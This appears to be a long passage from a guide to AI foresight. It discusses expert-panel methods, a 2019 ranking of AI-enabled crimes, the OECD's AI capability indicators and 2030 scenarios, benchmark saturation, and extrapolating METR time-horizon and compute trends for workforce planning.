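| | Direction fairly clear | Direction highly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Matters greatly** | Agents write more of firms' code: plan for it | Whether firms still hire beginners: critical uncertainty |
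| **Matters less** | Coding tools get more frequent updates: note it | Which company sells the most popular tool: watch it |

The critical uncertainties go into the scenarios, because they could change the decision and a plan based on a single forecast would be fragile.

A panel of nine can be uncertain in two ways about whether firms will hire beginners. All nine may say that they don't know, or five may be sure that firms will and four sure that they won't. In the second case, each person reports low uncertainty although the panel as a whole has no answer. The organiser should therefore ask each panellist which way they expect the factor to go and how sure they are, and count either pattern as uncertainty.

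Kemp and colleagues combined plausibility, novelty and impact in a single score, which lowers the ranking of unlikely but severe events. They considered separate scores and uncertainty estimates but rejected both, partly because of the extra work and partly because experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty. The extra work matters for a list of 83 issues, but a team could use one score for the long list and two for the short list. With 41 issues, the second round would need 82 scores, about as many as the first.

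Panels can use other axes for other purposes. For *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, 14 professionals plotted ten issues by social agreement and scientific certainty. This separates issues that need more research from those where the science is fairly settled but the public is divided.

### A scan of AI-enabled crime

In February 2019, 31 people met for two days to rank the ways in which criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and defence, and seven from companies. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, report the results. The delegates worked in mixed groups of four to six and rated each crime on four criteria:

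- **Harm** to victims and society.
- **Criminal profit**, which includes non-financial aims such as terror.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Defeatability**, where a high score means that the crime is hard to stop.

For each criterion, the groups used a form of Q-sorting, placing sticky notes on a grid of seven columns with 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares. People therefore don't have to argue over the exact order of middling items. The grid also makes every rating relative, so even a set of trivial crimes would include one with the maximum score for harm. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged similar crimes, averaged the scores across the six groups and put the four criteria on a common scale. They say the final list has 18 crimes, but they describe 20.

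The overall score was the lower of two sums: achievability plus defeatability, representing the likelihood of success, and harm plus profit, representing the damage. A crime therefore could not rank high on likelihood or damage alone. Crashing a financial market scored high for harm and profit but low for achievability, so it landed in the middle group. Within each sum, though, a high score could make up for a low one. Using driverless vehicles as weapons reached the top group because it seemed highly achievable, even though barriers would stop the vehicles fairly easily.

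Audio and video impersonation ranked first. The other five crimes in the top group were driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Cyberattacks that use machine learning were in the middle group, and forged art and music ranked last.

Later evidence supports the concern about impersonation and phishing. Weinfass reports in *How AI is transforming crime* that generative AI is already changing fraud, child sexual exploitation and radicalisation. But the 2019 list has no separate entries for the last two. One reason may be that the delegates worried most about crimes that work at scale. They rated AI-assisted stalking low for harm because it targets one person at a time.

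Other ratings are out of date because AI has become more general. Cyberattacks missed the top group partly because delegates were unsure how achievable they were, but AISI now finds that models' cyber abilities double every few months. Delegates rated blackmail fairly low for achievability because criminals would have to coordinate several AI techniques. A single general-purpose model can now search a victim's emails, find a secret and write the threat. The organisers' briefing had described general AI as "a distant prospect". If all six groups started from that assumption, comparing their scores could not have revealed the mistake. The low rating for forgery is only partly out of date, because AI can now produce convincing digital pictures and music, but forging an oil painting still requires making a physical object.

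Recent news probably influenced the ratings too. People give too much weight to events that come easily to mind, and the workshop followed vehicle attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and Caldwell and colleagues cite it in support of the high achievability score for fake news. News can be a good guide, as it was for text generators. It is too early to call the rating for driverless attacks wrong, because the 15 years run until 2034.

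Each workshop group talked openly and agreed a joint rating, without the private scores or second round that a Delphi exercise would use. One confident delegate could therefore have swayed a whole group, and any disagreement within a group went unrecorded. The organisers reported the spread between groups but had too little data to analyse it in detail.

They also plotted each crime's harm and profit against how hard it would be to defeat. On that chart, the most promising targets for intervention are crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. A police force with a limited budget might do better to start with those than with the crimes ranked highest overall.

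### How well the remedies work

The best evidence is about Delphi as a whole. By Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi beat ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in one. Compared with simple averages of judgements from people who never interacted, it won 12 times, lost twice and tied twice. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These tallies leave out the size of the differences, and most participants were students, some of whom answered questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. The evidence makes a good case for using some structured procedure instead of a meeting, but gives little reason to expect accurate judgements about AI in 2030.

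Rowe and Wright tested what to share between rounds by showing some people the others' reasons, some only the averages and some nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. This is some evidence that an organiser should send out the reasons along with the scores.

The evidence for using devil's advocates is weaker. In the bioengineering scan, the two people allowed to propose speculative issues suggested nine, and four reached the final list, compared with 20 of 83 overall. That is a very small sample, and persuading the panel doesn't show that they were right.

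Most other remedies are untested proposals. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews the biases and the methods that might reduce them, and calls for more research. *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* (Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke, 2020) recommends changes to scenario methods based on psychological research, but does not test those changes.

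Delphi can also introduce biases. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (Winkler and Moser, 2016) includes the bandwagon effect, in which panellists move towards the majority once they see the feedback. Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panels that don't seek consensus, such as the bioengineering one, avoid part of this problem. Sackman also argued that the results of experts and laypeople are mostly indistinguishable, which is another reason not to choose panellists for their eminence.

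Few people have checked expert panels' judgments against what happened later. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, revisited an exercise on medical devices after five years and traced its false alarms and misses to expert biases. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland describe a review of the first conservation scan, which found that five of the 15 topics, including microplastics, had clearly grown in importance. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had made little difference. This is a respectable record, but the review did not cover issues the panel had missed, and nobody compared the panel's list with one a single well-read person might have written.

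Vague wording also makes success easy to claim. Sutherland and colleagues looked back at "artificial superintelligence", an issue from the 2016 scan, and concluded that it had developed rapidly, but their evidence was mostly about AI that identifies species, processes recordings and draws maps. A panel can prevent this by writing down, next to each issue, what would count as evidence that it had happened.

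## Describing the range of future AI capability on a common scale

How capable AI will become is a critical uncertainty in almost any scan of the field. To describe it, a team needs capability levels that people outside AI can understand and that two analysts would apply the same way.

### Why one axis misleads

The simplest scale ranks AI systems from weak to strong. OpenAI created an internal scale with five levels leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-like intelligence. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models*, ChatGPT and its rivals were at level 1 at the time. This kind of scale is easy to explain, but it only works if a system's abilities improve together.

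The model with the highest overall score may not be the best at a particular skill. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra scores 164. The skills ministry, which wants to know how well agents write software, would pick the wrong leader if it used the overall score.

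A second index ranks the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 for general intelligence, five points below Fable 5.1 and level with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Epoch AI places Sol well behind Astra. This difference need not mean that either organisation made a mistake, because an overall score depends on which tests it includes and how much each one counts, and no weighting suits every purpose. On coding, which involves fewer weighting choices, both organisations place Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra.

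A single axis is even less useful for 2030, because it represents future AI as a stronger version of today's. An AI that programs excellently but still can't clear a table would be rated "halfway to human", the same as one that is mediocre at both.

### Nine indicators with five levels

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, spent five years developing an alternative with more than 50 outside experts. In June 2025 it published beta versions of nine capability indicators, each a scale with five described levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages for a Google search. At level 5, AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark the main steps between the two.

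| Indicator | What it covers | AI in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing language | 3 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps to analyse, predict or explain | 2 |
| Creativity | Producing things that are valuable, new and surprising | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know | 2 |
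| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and recalling information | 3 |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes in varied conditions | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in a natural environment | 2 |

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed them, some looking at the whole framework and others at single scales. The group based the scales on human abilities rather than job tasks because a modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks, and most mix several abilities. Human abilities also change very little, so the OECD doesn't have to redraw the scales for every new model. The OECD technical report contains a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness,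 which the beta release left out.

The experts rated AI using formal tests where they existed. Language and vision have had such tests for decades. Social interaction and creativity had few, so for these the experts relied more on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the clustering of ratings at 2 and 3 is an indirect result of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so in the first edition AI was bound to land near the middle. The ratings are therefore not evidence that AI is about halfway there.

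The ratings also cover several kinds of AI, and *From PISA to AI*, an article by the OECD team, points out that different kinds lead on different scales. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were best at language. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, got the highest rating for creativity, and older software that follows explicit rules got the highest for problem solving. Language models alone got a 2 for creativity and a 1 for problem solving, so a firm that read the whole column as a description of ChatGPT would have overestimated it.

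### How the OECD built its four scenarios

In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, the OECD used these scales to describe where AI might be in 2030. It first reviewed the research literature and evidence on AI capabilities up to October 2025, which gave it a list of uncertainties.

One of the most important uncertainties is whether "reasoning" training will carry over to other kinds of work. Developers reward a model for steps that lead to a correct answer, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody knew how much this would help with tasks such as managing a project. The team also asked whether larger models would keep improving performance, whether AI could continue learning after release, and whether developers would get enough electricity.

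Another uncertainty was how much AI would speed up its own development, and the evidence on this conflicted. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company found that coding assistants helped developers finish tasks 26 per cent faster. In another trial, the tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent, although the developers believed they had saved time. All these trials tested tools that are now more than a year old.

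Next, the team interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics from four continents. It asked them eight questions, including what AI would reliably do by 2030, what it would still fail at, how much human help it would need and whether its abilities would advance together. Eight experts are listed with a university and one with AISI. None represented a company that builds frontier AI, so the interviews probably missed what those companies knew about their unreleased models.

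The team then built the scenarios using standard foresight methods, including horizon scanning, mapping the drivers of change and technology road-mapping, and used trend calculations to make them more concrete. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios, and the OECD did not assign probabilities to them.

In **Progress Stalls**, the best AI of 2030 is much like that of 2025, but easier to use and more widely used. The OECD compares this to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. In **Progress Slows**, AI handles clearly defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, and people still review its important decisions. The OECD compares this to antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.

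In **Progress Continues**, AI can carry out many professional projects that take a person about a month, provided the work is entirely digital. People set the direction and the limits. This scenario parallels Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power over five decades. In **Progress Accelerates**, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its own broad goals, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers. The OECD's example of such a speed-up is the falling cost of DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020.

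| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

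Slows and Continues have the same scores for language and social interaction. A minister who judges AI by chatting with it could therefore struggle to tell which scenario is happening, even though AI does a few days' work unaided in Slows and a month's in Continues.

The table also shows how wide the levels are. In Slows, five of the nine scores are the same as in 2024. The OECD expects some progress on all five, but less than a full level.

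### What separate dimensions add

The four main scenarios assume that AI abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative rates. To relax this assumption, the OECD added two variants to each scenario. The two variants of the Continues scenario illustrate why nine scores are better than one.

In Forgetful AI, systems get much better at creative work and at checking their own reasoning, but poor memory limits them. Developers give them databases of notes and let them take in very long texts at once, but the systems struggle to find the right information. They tend to fail at any task that requires them to learn something lasting after training. They are also worse at social interaction, which depends on remembering people, and at problems that depend on context.

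In Digital-Only AI, systems think and remember as well as in the main scenario, but progress on physical tasks falls even further behind. The variants differ from the main scenario on only six indicators:

| Indicator | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 4 | 4 | 3 |
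| Physical manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each variant loses three points, so both total 30 across the nine indicators and have the same average, but they have very different implications for the skills ministry. If AI is forgetful, a beginner who spends two years getting to know a firm's software still has something to offer that an agent doesn't. If AI is digital-only, programmers lose that advantage, and the ministry might do better to pay for courses in plumbing or nursing. Averaging the scores is also questionable, because the step from 2 to 3 in vision may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5 in language.

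Separate scores can also be compared with what a job requires. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils' different needs. The OECD tentatively puts this task at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. In the Continues scenario, AI reaches the required level for problem solving but scores only 4 for language and 3 for social interaction. It reaches all three required levels only in the Accelerates scenario.

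*The OECD AI exposure measure* extends this comparison to whole occupations. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision, a difference that a single ranking of exposed jobs would hide.

### What the experts disagreed about

The nine experts expected AI in 2030 to be somewhere between Slows and Continues. They thought it would advance fastest on well-defined problems with plenty of data, such as those in mathematics and programming. They expected slower progress in robotics and in long, open-ended work with other people.

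Experts disagreed about how far current methods can go. Some thought that AI could become more creative if developers trained it by trial and error on longer tasks, while others thought that current designs limit its creativity. Some expected that models trained on images and sensor data could come to understand space, time and cause in the physical world, but others thought this would take a new kind of system. They also disagreed about whether good short-term reasoning would lead to good long-term planning. Some found superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

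The OECD concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to rule out any of the four scenarios. This fairly weak finding doesn't make them equally likely, and the experts' own expectations favoured the middle two. The OECD also gives reasons to doubt each scenario. Its argument against a stall, for example, is that even disappointing returns from larger models would probably bring some improvement. The four scenarios also don't cover every possibility, since AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop.

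The conclusion also rests on evidence from October 2025. The OECD's figure for what AI could do if progress stalled was software tasks of about four hours, but METR had already measured 12 hours by the time the paper came out in February 2026.

### Weaknesses of the scale

The scales stop at human level. In the OECD's superintelligence variant, seven of the nine scores are ">5", so a system slightly better than people would get the same score as one whose discoveries nobody could understand. The OECD distinguishes AI that does human tasks faster or more accurately from AI that does things people can't do at all, but it leaves the second kind to future versions. The scales also differ in whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

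AI can score below 5 on a scale and still be better than people at some of the tasks it covers. In 2024, rule-following software was already superhuman at planning logistics, but it got a 2 for problem solving because the scale covers much more than logistics. In Continues, AI outperforms professionals in many kinds of structured reasoning and still gets a 4. A government that waits for a 5 to prepare could be unready for very large effects.

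Deciding on a level also takes judgement, and the OECD's rules are inconsistent. One chapter of its report requires AI to show "most aspects" of a level and another requires "all aspects". The difference matters for language, where the experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models got a 3 because they met most of the description, but they would have got a 2 under the stricter rule because they reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn during use.

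The scales are also inconsistent with each other. AI should stop making things up at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help prevent this, appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that these differences may need fixing and that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

The ratings also go out of date. The experts finished them in November 2024, and 15 months later the scenario paper still used them as its starting point. Its scores for the Stalls scenario, which is supposed to freeze AI at its 2025 level, are exactly the 2024 ratings. In the meantime, developers had released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which the OECD had left for its next edition. So the low end of the range is probably too low.

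The OECD team planned to update the scales in early 2026, and the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed the update as a priority for the year. In mid-2026, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included the new exposure measure but no new ratings.

### Why fixed tests wear out

A team could avoid much of this judgement by defining its range with test scores, but tests go out of date too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports these figures. Epoch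 AI revised the problems between the two results, but a revision can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. A test also reveals little about the differences between models when nearly all of them fail it. The best scores on Tier 4 rose from near the bottom to near the top in 14 months. If a team had defined the top of its range for 2030 as "solves nearly all of Tier 4", AI would have reached it more than three years early.

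Epoch AI's newer test should stay useful for longer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a list of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. Because nobody had solved them, a model couldn't have memorised the answers, and the test can measure ability beyond what mathematicians have achieved. But the list is fixed and covers only one subject, and it is hard to know in advance how difficult an unsolved problem is.

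Even a precise score can depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 saturated, citing a score of 99.9 per cent. According to Mercer (2026), in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, the organisation that runs the test recorded 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the provider's models and 62.7 per cent with its standard software. Whether the test is saturated depends on which set-up one considers fair.

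High scores may also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. The OECD points out that most benchmarks consist of short, clearly defined tasks with easily checked answers, which leaves out things like teaching a student or designing a building. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world.

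Described levels stay meaningful for longer. To reach level 3 for robotic intelligence, a robot has to carry out tasks with several steps and work reliably with people, however many test questions AI has learned to answer. But broad levels can miss rapid change. The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 might not move AI up even one level in problem solving, because that scale also covers messy practical problems unrelated to mathematics.

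The sensible compromise is to keep the levels fixed, attach tests to each level as evidence, with their dates, and replace the tests when they stop being informative. The OECD plans to look for levels that lack good tests and to start developing new tests in 2027.

The skills ministry also needs a narrower scale, since the OECD considers its indicators too broad for judging specific uses of AI. It could write its own levels for software work. Level 2 might be repairing a fault that somebody has already located, and level 4 might be keeping a firm's whole system running for a month. The ministry could also extend the scale beyond human level by adding a level 6 for work that no human team could do.

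## Using trends to put numbers on the range

A team can use described levels to record what kind of work AI might do by 2030. To estimate how much and how soon, analysts usually extend a trend in either measured ability or the resources developers put into training. The measure of ability they use most often is the task time horizon.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR gives AI agents a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, most of which take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the successful times to get each task's length. Each agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *L*:

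*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length *L* at which *p* is one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are also new to the task, so an employee who knows the system would often need less time.

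"Half the time" is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that reruns the agent on failed tasks will therefore succeed on only some of them.

### Extending the trend to 2030

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, its length after *t* months is

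*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months.

The Government Office for Science cites a rise in time horizon from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so the doubling time *d* is 3.07 months. METR's long-run average, which the OECD also uses, is seven months. Both figures can be right, because the average covers models released since 2019 and the pace has picked up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already mentioned a possible change to a four-month doubling time in 2024.

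The starting point has moved as well. METR published new measurements in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence on how far AI could speed up its own development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The table extends both starting points to December 2030. The 14-month row assumes progress at half its long-run pace.

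| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 210 hours | 450 hours |
| 7 months | 3,700 hours | 5,100 hours |
| 3.6 months | 850,000 hours | 500,000 hours |
| 3.07 months | 5.8 million hours | 2.6 million hours |

The choice of *d* matters far more than the choice of starting point. Using the newer start changes each figure by a factor of about two at most, while moving from the top row to the bottom changes it by a factor of thousands. At the fast end, even rounding 3.07 months to 3.1, a difference of about one day, reduces the 5.8 million hours to 5.1 million.

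A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so 3,700 hours is nearly two years of work and 5.8 million is about 2,900 years. Nobody has ever set an AI system a task that long, and it is unclear what such a task would be. A project that large normally takes thousands of people, and METR doesn't count a job as long if people could easily split it into independent parts. The bottom rows show what the formula does when *d* is small and provide very little information about 2030.

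The recent record still gives some reason to doubt the slow rows. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because the pace might have quickened, and put only a one-in-five chance on more than 40 hours. By November the horizon had reached about 40. But going from 12 hours to 40 in nine months implies a doubling time of just over five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR now reports. Two points can't settle this, especially when the 12-hour figure is so uncertain.

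### How the OECD extended the trend

The OECD used a different version of the formula for each of its four scenarios. *d* stays the same in Progress Continues, but the pace changes in the other three. The table applies the OECD's rules to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes seven months.

| Scenario | Rule | 50% horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once more and stops | 4.6 hours |
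| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | about 60 hours |
| Continues | Each doubling takes seven months | about 710 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | about 250,000 hours |

Under the Accelerates rule, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, starting at 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in mid-2031. If each doubling took 30 per cent less time than the last, the series would add up to 23 months and end in 2027, which is the year the OECD gives for this scenario on that assumption. The OECD gives 2034 with a 3 per cent speed-up and 2037 with none. It calls its 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary".

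The OECD caps the measure at 43,830 minutes, which it describes as roughly one month, because it assumes that the measure breaks down beyond that. The cap is sensible, but it counts every hour of a calendar month, about 730 in total. Someone who works 160 hours a month would need more than four and a half months for a task of that length. A reader who takes "one month" to mean a month of work will therefore set the limit much too low.

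One of the OECD's starting figures also looks wrong. The text gives 217 minutes as the length of software tasks that GPT-5 could complete half the time, while a table in the same annex gives 137 minutes. METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so somebody probably read "2:17" as 217. The error amounts to less than five months of progress at a seven-month doubling time and wouldn't change the scenarios. But a quick look at the original source was enough to find it, and a team should check the source of any number it is about to extend by several years.

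The OECD repeated the exercise for six other kinds of task, using METR's 2025 figures. The horizon for driving was 93 minutes and doubled every 20 months. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was under two minutes but doubled every four months. METR warns that much of this data is less robust than the software data. Still, a transport department that applied the software trend to driving would be using a doubling time almost three times too short.

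### How uncertain the measurements are

The 12-hour figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. If *d* is seven months, that interval alone gives a range of about 1,700 to 21,000 hours for 2030.

The interval is so wide because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates too, so the 40-hour starting point is less reliable than it looks.

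*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to see how much errors in the human times matter. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope. But in a 58-month projection, changing a seven-month doubling time by 10 per cent either way gives horizons from 2,200 to 7,100 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

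Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling is equally hard. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the UK figures, nearly three of the 7.5 doublings between 4 minutes and 12 hours fall in this easier stretch, so the doubling time of 3.07 months probably overstates the pace to expect from here.

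### Reliability and real work

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, but METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success. GPT-5's was only 26 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon has grown at about the same pace as the 50 per cent one but lags it by about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months when *d* is seven. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

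The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be larger still. METR's tasks have complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. In one study in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, it puts the time horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are extrapolated from another index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the direction of the result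 is hard to dispute, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the jobs employees give them than on METR's original tasks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend, it would lag behind the tests by 18 months when *d* is 3.6 and by almost three years when *d* is seven. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. If that is right, the lag is getting longer.

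### Asking for a date instead of a length

The skills ministry needs to know whether agents will be able to do a junior programmer's month of work, about 160 hours, before it commits to a training scheme in spring 2028. Getting there from 40 hours takes two more doublings. The ministry doesn't need to know whether the horizon in 2030 will be 5,000 hours or 500,000. The dates for 80 per cent success assume that the gap between the horizons at the two success rates is still the one measured for GPT-5.

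| Doubling time | 160 hours at 50% success | 160 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 months | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| 14 months | March 2029 | early 2032 |

These dates are much less sensitive to *d* than the lengths for 2030. Doubling *d* only doubles the waiting time, but it can change the length at a fixed date a thousandfold. The first two doublings also stay fairly close to what METR has tested. The dates apply to tidy test tasks, so the ministry should treat them as the earliest plausible dates for real jobs. If the horizon passes 160 hours well before June 2027, even the fastest row was too slow, and the ministry will have to redo the table.

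### Ranges from compute, power, data and algorithms

Analysts can also start from the inputs developers need to train a model. They project the supply of each input, find the one that runs short first and work out how large a training run it would allow. The OECD's review of these inputs draws mostly on estimates from 2024.

The compute used to train frontier models has quadrupled every year. If that continues, developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Chips give only about 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of a training run has also risen, by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2015 and 2024. For the trend to continue, investors have to keep believing that the next model will earn back its cost.

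Electricity is likely to run short first, around 2030. The largest training run could then need 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. Developers can spread a run over several sites to avoid overloading one local grid, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. Chip production and data could become limits at about the same time or slightly later. Developers' use of web text is growing faster than the supply, but they can also train on video, audio and AI-generated material.

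One limit should take effect sooner. Developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold a year, from a small base. Once reasoning training uses most of the total compute, which the OECD's sources expected in 2026, it can grow only as fast as the total, or fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicts on similar grounds that horizons will return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027. By November, METR's 3.6-month doubling time showed no clear sign of this slowdown.

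Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level at predicting text halved about every eight months. Analysts multiply this gain by the growth in compute to get "effective compute". Over the four years to December 2030, fourfold annual growth gives 256 times the compute, and halving every eight months makes each unit 64 times as useful, so effective compute rises about 16,000-fold. In an invented low case, compute only doubles each year and algorithms improve at half the speed, so effective compute rises 128-fold.

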